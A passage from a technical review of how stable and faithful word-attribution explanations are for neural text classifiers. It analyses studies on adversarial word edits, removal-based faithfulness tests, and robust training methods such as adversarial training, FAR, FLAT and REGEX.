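$$a_{\text{tedious}} = \frac{1.0 + 0.1}{2} = 0.55, \qquad a_{\text{dull}} = \frac{0.9 + 0}{2} = 0.45$$

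The same calculation with "boring" gives 0.50 and 0.60.

| Method | "tedious" before | "dull" before | "tedious" after | "boring" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Leave-one-out (drop in output) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With the two neutral words counted as zeros, the Pearson correlation between the attributions before and after the edit is −0.33 for Integrated Gradients and 0.96 for Shapley values. By this measure, Integrated Gradients appears unstable and Shapley values appear almost perfectly robust. But the top word changes under both methods, so both would be unstable by a measure that depends mainly on the top-ranked word, such as RBO with a small $p$.

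Every number in the table is correct. "Tedious" alone set the output of the first text, and "boring" alone set the output of the second. The Shapley values are also correct, but they measure something broader, which is what each word would add if the other might be missing.

The jump comes from how the model combines the words. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and deleting one word at a time all give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a baseline of zero. If the toy model added the scores, each of these methods would give "tedious" 1.0 before and after the edit, and only the replaced word's score would change.

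The toy model is a tiny ReLU network, since the larger of $a$ and $b$ equals $b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, and the edit crosses its kink. With softplus in place of ReLU, the edit lowers the gradient for "tedious" from 0.73 to 0.27 at $\beta = 10$, but only from 0.52 to 0.48 at $\beta = 1$. However, at $\beta = 1$ the smoothed model outputs 1.64 for the original text instead of 1.0, so the steadier highlights belong to a noticeably different function.

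### The dispute over unstable explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hold that similar inputs should not have substantially different explanations, and Ivankay and colleagues treat a violation as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. More recently, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find explanations that reflect a model's actual reasoning.

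By this standard, Integrated Gradients is unfaithful to the toy model, even though it credits the word that set the output. The disagreement is over what counts as the model's reasoning. If the reasoning is the general rule "take the larger score", it is the same for both texts, and the explanation arguably should be too. But if it is how the particular words in a text produced the output, then it has changed, and an unchanged explanation would be wrong. Attribution methods explain single predictions, which favours the second reading.

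In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that a model's reasoning can change even when its prediction does not. An unchanged class is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since with two classes even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time. Small edits are known to change predictions, so presumably they can also change the reasoning behind a prediction that stays the same. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features.

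One reply is to require more than an unchanged class, as Yin and colleagues do by limiting changes in the model's score, but this doesn't settle whether the moved highlights are wrong either. If "boring" scored 1.01 instead of 1.1, the toy model's output would rise by only 0.01 and all the credit would still move. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to tell whether the model or the explanation method is responsible for low stability.

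A better reply is that an accurate highlight can still mislead the reader. Someone who sees only "tedious" highlighted may conclude that the model would no longer classify the review as negative without that word, when the output would fall only to 0.9. The highlight's instability is a useful sign that another word matters almost as much. *ExSum* likewise treats robustness as a matter of how understandable an explanation is, because erratic behaviour makes general patterns harder to find. This is a good reason to want steadier explanations, but not to call the unstable ones unfaithful.

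### A classifier that shows which words it used

Ju and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning can change while its prediction stays the same. They trained a two-stage classifier rather than use an attribution method, because the reliability of those methods was in dispute. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second predicts from only those words. If the selection changes completely, the prediction must rest on different words.

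For sentences from film reviews, the first stage selected 20% of the words, and the classifier was right 85.6% of the time. Ju and colleagues then adapted TextFooler to look for synonym swaps that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the class. They counted a synonym as the same word as the one it replaced. When up to 10% of the words were swapped, the new selection shared no words with the original selection in 31.8% of the sentences. With 20% swapped, this rose to 50.5%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the selections changed less but still considerably.

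This shows that a model's reasoning can change while its prediction stays the same, but not how often that happens in an ordinary BERT classifier. Twenty per cent of a typical 19-word sentence is about four words, so a word just outside the selection can easily displace one inside it, as "boring" displaces "tedious" in the toy model. BERT has no such cut-off. The experiment also lacks a comparison with random swaps, and TextFooler's swaps don't always preserve the sentence's meaning.

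Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models trained to resist adversarial edits, and excluding low-confidence predictions. The first proposal is sensible, and *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) already argued that better explanation methods are not enough without better models. The second would probably help less, because RoBERTa's highlights moved in Sinha and colleagues' tests even though its average confidence stayed high.

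### Separating the model from the explanation method

In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to find out whether the model or the explanation method causes explanations to change. They added random noise either to the word vectors before the model processed them or to the probabilities it produced. Noise in the probabilities bypasses the model, so any change it caused in the explanations would have to come from the explanation method. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on three types of classifier and four datasets.

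Noise in the word vectors steadily lowered the rank correlation between explanations. Noise in the probabilities left both the correlation and the top five words unchanged at every noise level. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is the main source of fragile explanations.

The complete absence of an effect should raise doubts. At the highest level, the noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for probabilities between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues do not say whether they drew new noise for each of LIME's thinned copies or used the same noise for all copies of a text. If they used the same noise, every copy's probability was shifted by the same amount and divided by the same number. LIME's linear model absorbs the shift in its constant term and rescales all the weights together, so the ranking cannot change as long as the divisor is positive. The result would then follow from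 the arithmetic alone and would not be evidence about LIME.

Fresh noise for each copy would have had a large effect. Tang and colleagues used 200 copies per text. If each copy drops about half the words, the error in each word's score would be roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} = \frac{2 \times 1}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.14$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m$ the number of copies. If 20 words shared a total score of 1 equally, each would have 0.05, about a third of the error. A ranking would hardly survive that, so the first design seems much more likely.

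They also calculated the condition number of LIME's regression, which measures how much it can magnify errors. In 500 simulations with texts of 20 words, the condition number was always below 7, and for texts of up to 40 words it was mostly below 13. A matrix with a value under 30 usually counts as stable, but even a value of 7 means that a 5% error in the probabilities could become an error of about 35% in the scores. The simulated texts were also much shorter than the film reviews in the main experiment, which averaged 268 words.

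How far the highlights move depends on both the model, which determines what an edit changes, and the explanation method, which determines how much of that change appears in the highlights. In the toy example, the same edit to the same model reverses the Integrated Gradients attributions but barely moves the Shapley values. Tang and colleagues may still be right that the model matters most.

### Steady explanations that carry no information

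Explanations are naturally somewhat sensitive when the model itself is sensitive. Yeh and colleagues warn that removing this sensitivity may push an explanation towards being the same for every input, which would make it perfectly robust but useless.

The danger is real when auditors combine robustness and faithfulness into a single score. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a trust score

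$$T(x) = \alpha R(x) + \beta F(x), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $R$ is the explanation's stability under random noise, $F$ is its fidelity, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With equal weights, a constant explanation with no fidelity at all gets 0.5. An explanation with a fidelity of 0.8 that moves a good deal under noise, with an $R$ of 0.2, gets the same. The framework also has to deal with a version of SHAP that sometimes gives every feature a score of zero. It adds a tiny constant to each score to avoid dividing by zero, which turns the explanation into equal scores for everything. If noise leaves the zeros in place, this empty explanation has a perfect robustness of 1. Reporting the two numbers separately would avoid the problem.

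Robustness and faithfulness do not always conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that averaging explanations over a region can greatly reduce faithfulness, but that gradient explanations can be both robust and faithful when the model's gradients are smooth. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the balance between the two as a choice to make for each task. An auditor who wants to know exactly how a model reached one decision should accept less robustness than a doctor who wants to know which symptoms generally matter.

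How much measured faithfulness an explanation loses when it is stabilised also depends on the test. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that a stabilising procedure slightly lowered the scores of some explanation methods on ordinary faithfulness tests but raised them significantly on new tests designed to be robust. The improvement on the new tests is less impressive than it sounds, because those tests probably reward some of the same stability that the procedure adds.

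### Tests that remove words

Since nobody can observe a large model's reasoning directly, most studies test faithfulness by removing words. If $r$ is the set of words with the highest scores, two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_l(x) - f_l(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_l(x) - f_l(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output for the predicted class when the highlighted words are removed, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and a small drop is good.

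Even on the toy model, these tests can mislead. Integrated Gradients ranks "tedious" first, but removing it lowers the output only from 1.0 to 0.9, a comprehensiveness of 0.1, because "dull" still keeps the output high. The low score is due to this redundancy in the text rather than a poor explanation. Sufficiency is more informative here, since the output stays at 1.0 when only "tedious" remains.

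With real models, deleting words also leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the text is strange, or stay the same for equally poor reasons. Ju and colleagues tested a model that normally answered 65.7% of the questions in a reading test correctly. When they blanked out the questions, the model still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence.

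Deletion also breaks up phrases. Yin and colleagues give an example in which "not" and "hold" together make a sentence negative, yet the removal test ranks "hold" below "will". In a separate experiment on a program that analyses grammar, removing the important words left the analysis about 80% similar to the original, while small changes to those words' vectors left it about 95% similar. Because removing a word also disturbs the rest of the sentence, it is hard to tell how much the word mattered to one grammatical link.

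A removal test is also an attribution method itself. Removing a single word and measuring the drop is simply leave-one-out. Ju and colleagues therefore suspected that such tests favour whichever explanation method most resembles them, and compared three methods on a BERT classifier of film reviews:

- **Leave-one-out** deletes a word.
- **Marg** averages over replacements that BERT considers likely.
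- **HEDGE** scores a span of words by blanking out the rest of the sentence with padding.

They scored each method with three versions of the same test, in all of which higher is better:

| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words using BERT | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

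Each method scores best on the version of the test that most resembles how the method itself works. Some of the margins are small, but Ju and colleagues predicted this pattern, and it means a researcher could make any of the three methods come first by choosing the version. They conclude that nobody should use these tests to rank methods. That seems too strict when large differences persist across several versions, but a narrow lead on one version is very weak evidence that a method is better.

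*F-Fidelity* (2024) redesigns the removal test to reduce the effect of unnatural inputs. To check the new test, the study adds increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method, so that the correct order from most to least faithful is known in advance. F-Fidelity recovers this order better than earlier tests. This check is useful, but a test that detects added error in one method may still rank the less faithful of two different methods higher.

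### Whether stable methods do better on removal tests

Yin and colleagues measured both properties for the same methods on the same models. For each of three datasets, they explained BERT's predictions for 200 texts and averaged the results over three training runs. Stability here is the rank correlation after a search for the most damaging synonym swaps. The results for six established methods and random scores were:

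| Method | SST-2: removal | SST-2: stability | Yelp: removal | Yelp: stability | AG News: removal | AG News: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
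| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.39 |

The "removal" columns give comprehensiveness. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a neutral value, much like leave-one-out.

LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets and the lowest stability on two of them. The plain gradient is the most stable on all three but has much lower comprehensiveness. The two properties don't simply trade off, because DeepLIFT and gradient times input do poorly on both. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and stability is 0.43 on SST-2, −0.09 on Yelp and 0.09 on AG News. These values are rough with so few methods, but they give no reason to substitute stability for the removal test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites this study as evidence that robustness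 is quite effective, a claim stronger than these results support.

The most striking case is a BiLSTM, an older type of network, on AG News. The plain gradient has a stability of 0.81 there, but its comprehensiveness is 0.061, compared with 0.062 for random scores. This is partly because the plain gradient has no sign, so it also gives high scores to words that count against the prediction, and removing those words raises the output. The gradient may therefore describe the model's sensitivity correctly and still fail a test of which words support the prediction.

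LIME's random sampling probably accounts for some of its low stability, especially on the long Yelp reviews. Even so, every method in the table explained the same models, so the wide range of results makes it hard to believe that the model causes nearly all the instability.

### Highlights from retrained models

Explanations can also differ when the text stays the same and the model changes. Consistency here means agreement between retrained models rather than between similar inputs. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. Both classifiers in a pair used the same data, settings and pretrained language model. They did this with four language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets.

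The two classifiers in a pair gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of texts. Zafar and colleagues took 1,000 test texts per dataset and, where the predictions agreed, compared the top quarter of tokens for each classifier. For Integrated Gradients, the Jaccard index averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.82. In one sentence that both classified as positive, the plain gradient's top six tokens for the two classifiers had only "at" and "yarn" in common. One list also included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and the other included "heart" and "suspense".

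The Jaccard index makes the agreement look worse than it is. Two sets of equal size with an index of 0.56 share 72% of their tokens, and the index expected by chance for two random quarters of a text is only about 0.14. Still, a user who compared the two models' highlights would see clear differences.

Zafar and colleagues call the paired models almost "functionally equivalent" and count the differences in their explanations as a failure of the explanation methods. That judgment relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. But exact equivalence requires identical outputs for every input, not just the same class for 95% of a test set. A second toy model that scored "tedious" at 0.9 and "dull" at 1.0 would also label the original review "Negative", and Integrated Gradients would correctly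 credit a different word in each model. Zafar and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that a review often contains several words that support the same class.

Even if both explanations are faithful, the difference between them is a practical problem, because a company that retrains its classifier may show a customer new reasons for an unchanged decision. If small accidents of training determine which of several good reasons a model uses, users should not infer much from which one it uses.

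Some of the agreement between retrained models seems to have little to do with what they learned. In a second comparison, Zafar and colleagues replaced the final layers of a trained classifier with random ones and compared its highlights with the original's. For the plain gradient, the average Jaccard index was 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 between two trained models. Both versions of the classifier use the same underlying language model, which apparently determines most of the plain gradient's top tokens. For SHAP, the index fell from 0.65 between two trained models to 0.29, so its highlights depend much more on the trained layers. SHAP's agreement between retrained models is therefore more meaningful, although the plain gradient's is slightly higher.

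Zafar and colleagues were also troubled that the explanation methods passed a removal test on the untrained models. With BERT on SST-2, the untrained model's prediction changed after an average of 49% of tokens were removed in random order, but after only 26% in SHAP's order. This seems less worrying, because a network with random layers still computes something from its input, and a faithful method should identify the tokens on which the output depends, even if that output is useless.

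## Training models whose explanations resist edits

Tang and colleagues concluded that highlights change mainly because of the model. If so, training the model differently should make them more stable. The simplest option is adversarial training, which developers normally use to stop edits from flipping predictions. Newer methods also penalise changes in the explanation itself.

### Adversarial training

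In adversarial training, a program attacks the model while it is still learning and adds the edited texts to the training data with their original labels. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\Big[\ell(s, y) + \alpha\, \ell(s_{\text{adv}}, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell$ is the classification loss, $s_{\text{adv}}$ is the edited version of text $s$, and $y$ is the correct label. They set $\alpha$ to 1, so original and edited texts count equally.

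The attack runs thousands of times during training, so it must be fast. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, ranks words with a single gradient calculation instead of deleting them one by one, and it checks similarity with a small sentence encoder. On 1,000 film reviews it took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi attack only about 20% of the training texts in each round, because adding more edited texts often made the results worse.

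There is a plausible reason why this might also steady explanations. If an attacker could shift the word vectors by any small amount up to $\varepsilon$, the largest change in the output would be roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} |f_l(X + \delta) - f_l(X)| \approx \varepsilon\, \|\nabla f_l(X)\|$$

A model that resists such shifts must have small gradients, and its output probably has less curvature too. Some evidence for this comes from images, where the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that retraining on adversarial examples makes gradient maps less noisy.

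But small gradients aren't necessarily steady ones. Correlation and cosine ignore the size of the scores, so a gradient can shrink to a tenth of its length and still turn just as much. For Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline, which gives

$$\sum_i a_i(s_{\text{adv}}) - \sum_i a_i(s) = f_l(s_{\text{adv}}) - f_l(s)$$

Adversarial training can hold the right-hand side close to zero. This keeps the total of the scores nearly constant, but the way it is divided among the words can still change. In the toy classifier of the previous section, replacing "dull" with "boring" moved all the credit from "tedious" to "boring" while the text remained clearly negative, so there would be nothing for adversarial training to correct.

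Results for images may not carry over to text. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarially trained image classifiers often learn features that people find easier to interpret, but the same training can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

### Penalising changes in the explanation

A more direct approach is to put the explanation into the training objective. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, developed a general framework for doing this with images. In *DARE*, the medical paper, Ivankay and colleagues adapted it to text. Training alternates between two steps. The program first searches for an edited text that does as much damage as possible:

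$$s_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} \Big\{(1-\gamma)\, \ell(\tilde{s}, y) + \gamma\, d\big[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big]\Big\}$$

It then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_s \Big\{(1-\delta)\, \ell(s_{\text{adv}}, y) + \delta\, d\big[A(s_{\text{adv}}), A(s)\big]\Big\}$$

The weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set how much weight the search and the training step, respectively, give to the explanation rather than the prediction. If both are 0, the method reduces to adversarial training. For the cancer abstracts, Ivankay and colleagues set both to 0.85, which puts most of the weight on the explanation. They compute $d$ from the cosine between attributions and use Integrated Gradients for $A$.

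The image version finds its damaging input with small gradient steps, as the image attack by Ghorbani and colleagues does. In text, such steps would usually end at a point that corresponds to no word, so the text version uses DARE's search over replacement words. It also drops the condition that the predicted class must stay the same, because an edit that flips the prediction is useful for training.

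FAR takes a lot of computation and memory because the training step has to differentiate an attribution, such as Integrated Gradients, that already contains gradients. This requires keeping the intermediate results of several passes through the network in memory. On four large GPUs, Ivankay and colleagues trained on 4 abstracts or 8 drug reviews at a time, compared with 32 and 64 for adversarial training. FAR also can't train directly on LIME explanations, because it needs an attribution that it can differentiate with respect to the word vectors.

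The published settings for the drug reviews contradict each other. They give $\gamma$ as 0, which means the search would target only the prediction. But they also list a variant of FAR that, in the image paper, searches only for changes in the explanation, which would correspond to a $\gamma$ of 1. The discrepancy affects how to interpret the results, because with a $\gamma$ of 1 the model would train on almost exactly the attack later used to test it.

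### Results on medical texts

Ivankay and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and FAR on the three medical datasets. The table gives the average cosine between the attributions before and after a DARE attack, where higher is steadier, and the F1 score on unedited texts:

| Texts | Training | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Attention | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
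| Hallmarks of Cancer (abstracts) | Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| | Adversarial | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| | FAR | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Drug Reviews | Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| | Adversarial | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| | FAR | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-III (discharge summaries) | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
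| | Adversarial | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

FAR gave the most stable explanations wherever Ivankay and colleagues tested it. They report no FAR result for the discharge summaries, presumably because these texts run to 4,096 tokens and would have needed too much memory.

Adversarial training helped much less reliably. It made a large difference to Integrated Gradients on the cancer abstracts, almost none on the drug reviews, and none on the discharge summaries. The robustness constant $k$ for the summaries still improved from 2.8 to 2.5, but only because the attack had to use slightly worse edits, which lowered the average similarity of the edited texts from 0.82 to 0.80. The attribution distance stayed at 0.5, so $k$ went from 0.5/0.18 to 0.5/0.20.

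These results are also evidence against the idea that steadier predictions make explanations steadier. On the cancer abstracts, adversarial training raised the F1 score under attack only from 0.61 to 0.63, yet it made Integrated Gradients explanations considerably steadier. On the drug reviews, it raised the F1 score under attack from 0.60 to 0.67, but the steadiness of the Integrated Gradients explanations hardly changed.

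The effect of robust training on accuracy differs between datasets. On the drug reviews, both robust methods slightly improved the classifier. On the cancer abstracts, FAR lowered the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.73, mostly because precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.62. A medical user might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, even though its explanations change more under word edits.

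FAR trained only on Integrated Gradients, but explanations from the other three methods also became more robust. For DeepLIFT on the drug reviews, the cosine similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.77. This suggests that training changed the model itself and did not just tune one kind of score. However, the cosine similarity for DeepLIFT on the cancer abstracts was still only 0.24 after training.

### Testing a defence with its own attack

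The comparison probably makes FAR look better than it is. On the cancer abstracts, DARE generated both FAR's training edits and the test attacks, using the same medical language model, number of candidates and cap on replaced words. Adversarial training used the same language model and limits, but its edits targeted the prediction, so that model had less training against the kind of attack used in the test.

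Yoo and Qi call it "hardly surprising" that a model resists the attack it was trained on, and recommend testing it against other attacks. They trained classifiers on one of two attacks on predictions, A2T or a version that takes its replacements from a masked language model, and found that training on either one gave some protection against the other. An equivalent test for FAR would attack its explanations with TEF's synonyms or with replacements from a different language model, but Ivankay and colleagues didn't run one.

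DARE's replacements sometimes reverse a text's meaning, as when it changed "another failed med" to "another miracle med". A model trained on such an edit learns to give the new text the old rating and, with FAR, the old explanation, so it learns to treat "failed" and "miracle" alike. Its explanations might well become more stable, but only because the model has become worse at rating reviews.

Yoo and Qi found that adversarial training with replacements from a language model tended to lower accuracy, both on ordinary texts and on texts from other sources, whereas training with synonym vectors could raise it. *DARE* uses the language-model version, which would fit the lower F1 scores on the cancer abstracts and discharge summaries, but not the improvement on the drug reviews.

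### The adversarially trained BERT

Sinha and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on texts edited by TextFooler, using 10,000 attacked news items for AG News, and then ran ExplainFooler on it. Their results suggest that adversarial training does not make explanations of text more stable, although Ivankay and colleagues cite their work as showing that it does.

On AG News, with up to 10% of the words replaced, the L2 search lowered the hardened BERT's average rank correlation for Integrated Gradients to 0.38, compared with 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.73 for RoBERTa, which had ordinary training. The search alone can't account for this gap, because random synonyms also lowered the correlation more for the hardened BERT (to 0.63) than for DistilBERT (0.86) and RoBERTa (0.82). The gap was smaller on film-review sentences, at 0.53 for the hardened BERT against 0.65 and 0.64 for the others. With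 LIME on news items, however, the hardened BERT had the steadiest explanations of the three.

Although the hardened model's highlights were no steadier than DistilBERT's, its confidence fell less. After four word swaps in a news item, its confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.91, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.98 to 0.82.

This is still weak evidence that adversarial training does harm, because Sinha and colleagues didn't test the same BERT with ordinary training. Integrated Gradients explanations may be less stable for BERT than for DistilBERT and RoBERTa on these data, in which case adversarial training might have helped, hurt or made no difference. The conflict with *DARE* remains open and would be hard to settle from these results, since the two experiments also differ in their texts, models and replacement words.

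### Giving synonyms the same importance

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) provides part of the missing comparison. Chen and Ji, who had both also worked on ExplainFooler, argue that a robust model should give similar texts the same prediction for the same reasons. In their example, a model correctly classifies a film review as positive before and after an edit, but relies on "clever" in the original and on the neutral word "cinema" in the edited version. They consider this a hidden weakness and show that another edit can exploit it to flip a prediction.

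Their method, FLAT, gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary an importance score $\varphi_w$ between 0 and 1. The score depends only on the word and not on its context. During training, the model keeps each word with probability $\varphi_w$ and blanks it out otherwise. In use, it multiplies the word's vector by $\varphi_w$. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\varphi} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \eta\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i:\, w_i \ne w'_i} \big|\varphi_{w_i} - \varphi_{w'_i}\big|$$

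where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ covers the classification loss on original and edited texts, and $w'_i$ is the replacement for $w_i$. A further term inside $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ pushes most scores towards 0.5, so that only a few words stand out. The sum penalises the model whenever a word and its replacement differ in importance. In one test sentence, an adversarially trained convolutional network read "a very bad sign" as negative and "a very wicked sign" as positive. With FLAT, the network labelled both negative.

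Chen and Ji trained four kinds of network (LSTM, CNN, BERT and DeBERTa, a successor to BERT) on film-review sentences, full film reviews, news items and questions sorted by type. They measured how well the Integrated Gradients rankings agreed between original and edited texts. For BERT under TextFooler, the Kendall correlations were:

| Texts | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
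| SST-2 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| IMDB | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| AG News | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On AG News, adversarial training made BERT's explanations clearly less consistent, in line with the low figure in Sinha and colleagues' test. The full results, which also include a second attack, PWWS, suggest that the effect depends on the type of network. Adversarial training raised the correlation in 10 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 3 for the two older designs, but raised it in 4 and lowered it in 9 for BERT and DeBERTa. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but the results do not show that adversarial training reliably makes transformers' explanations more consistent.

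FLAT produced a higher correlation than ordinary training in all 32 comparisons. It generally didn't reduce accuracy much. With FLAT, BERT's accuracy on AG News rose from 93.6% to 94.1%, whereas adversarial training with the same attack lowered it to 90.3%.

However, TextFooler and PWWS are designed to flip the prediction, not to change the explanation, and they usually succeeded. The ordinary BERT classified only 4.7% of SST-2 sentences correctly under TextFooler, and FLAT raised that only to 12.4%. When the prediction flips, one would expect the explanation to change too. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) makes this a test of faithfulness, in which a faithful method should give the original and edited texts dissimilar explanations. By that standard, some of the agreement between explanations that Chen and Ji count in a model's favor is a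 fault.

Flipped predictions don't explain the differences between the training methods on AG News. The adversarially trained BERT and the FLAT version resisted TextFooler about equally well, with 30.7% and 32.3% of items still classified correctly, yet their correlations were 0.25 and 0.45. The number of replaced words might explain part of the drop from ordinary to adversarial training, because an attack has to change more words to fool a more robust model. But an attack would also have to change more words to fool FLAT, and its correlation rose.

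Part of FLAT's consistency follows from its design. If the model multiplies two synonyms by similar scores, they are more likely to get similar attributions. This seems legitimate, since the scores are part of the computation that the explanation should reflect. The drawback is that the model must rely partly on a fixed dictionary of important words.

Chen and Ji tested their models against unfamiliar attacks, but measured only the robustness of predictions. When trained on TextFooler edits, BERT had an accuracy on SST-2 under PWWS of 13.0% with adversarial training and 15.9% with FLAT, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training. Under an attack that takes its replacements from a masked language model, the accuracies were 1.0%, 5.3% and 0.9%, in the same order. Protection against one attack transferred weakly at best to others, which is a reason to doubt how far *DARE*'s results would transfer.

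### Training for faithful highlights

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, set out to improve faithfulness rather than robustness, but much of their method, REGEX, consists of making the model smoother. The loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

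$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}$ penalises large gradients with respect to the word vectors, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ penalises the largest change in the output that a small shift of those vectors can cause. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$, the program computes Integrated Gradients, masks the lowest-scored words, and trains the model's attention to match the Integrated Gradients scores on both the full and the masked text. Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual.

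They tested REGEX on six sets of reviews with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two removal measures, here scaled so that higher is better for both. A selection of the results, for models tested on the same kind of review they trained on, is:

| Reviews | Highlights | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, REGEX | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
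| SST | Random | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SST | Integrated Gradients | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| SST | DeepLIFT | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Amazon Pantry | Random | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Amazon Pantry | Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Amazon Pantry | DeepLIFT | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On SST the improvement looks real, since both methods gained while random highlights gained little or nothing. On Amazon Pantry, however, the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.52, but that of random highlights rose even more, to 0.55, which the explanations can't be responsible for. The REGEX model apparently just keeps its prediction better when it sees only a few words, whichever words they are. Comprehensiveness for Integrated Gradients fell on the same reviews, and only DeepLIFT still shows a clear gain over random highlights.

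Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, argue that removal tests can't fairly compare different models. They tested existing BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic Wikipedia comments and have similar F1 scores (90.3 and 90.7). They masked words in order of importance and scored each model by how few words it took to change the prediction. BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 86% of the comments even after every word was masked, compared with 9% for BERT. About nine in ten comments in the dataset are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score may only mean that it reasonably keeps classifying these comments as harmless.

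The problem is especially serious for robust training, which is meant to change how the model responds to altered inputs. REGEX also trains on partly masked texts, so the masked texts in the test are less unusual for its model than for the ordinary model. Comparing each method with random highlights on the same model, as in the table, removes some of this effect but probably not all.

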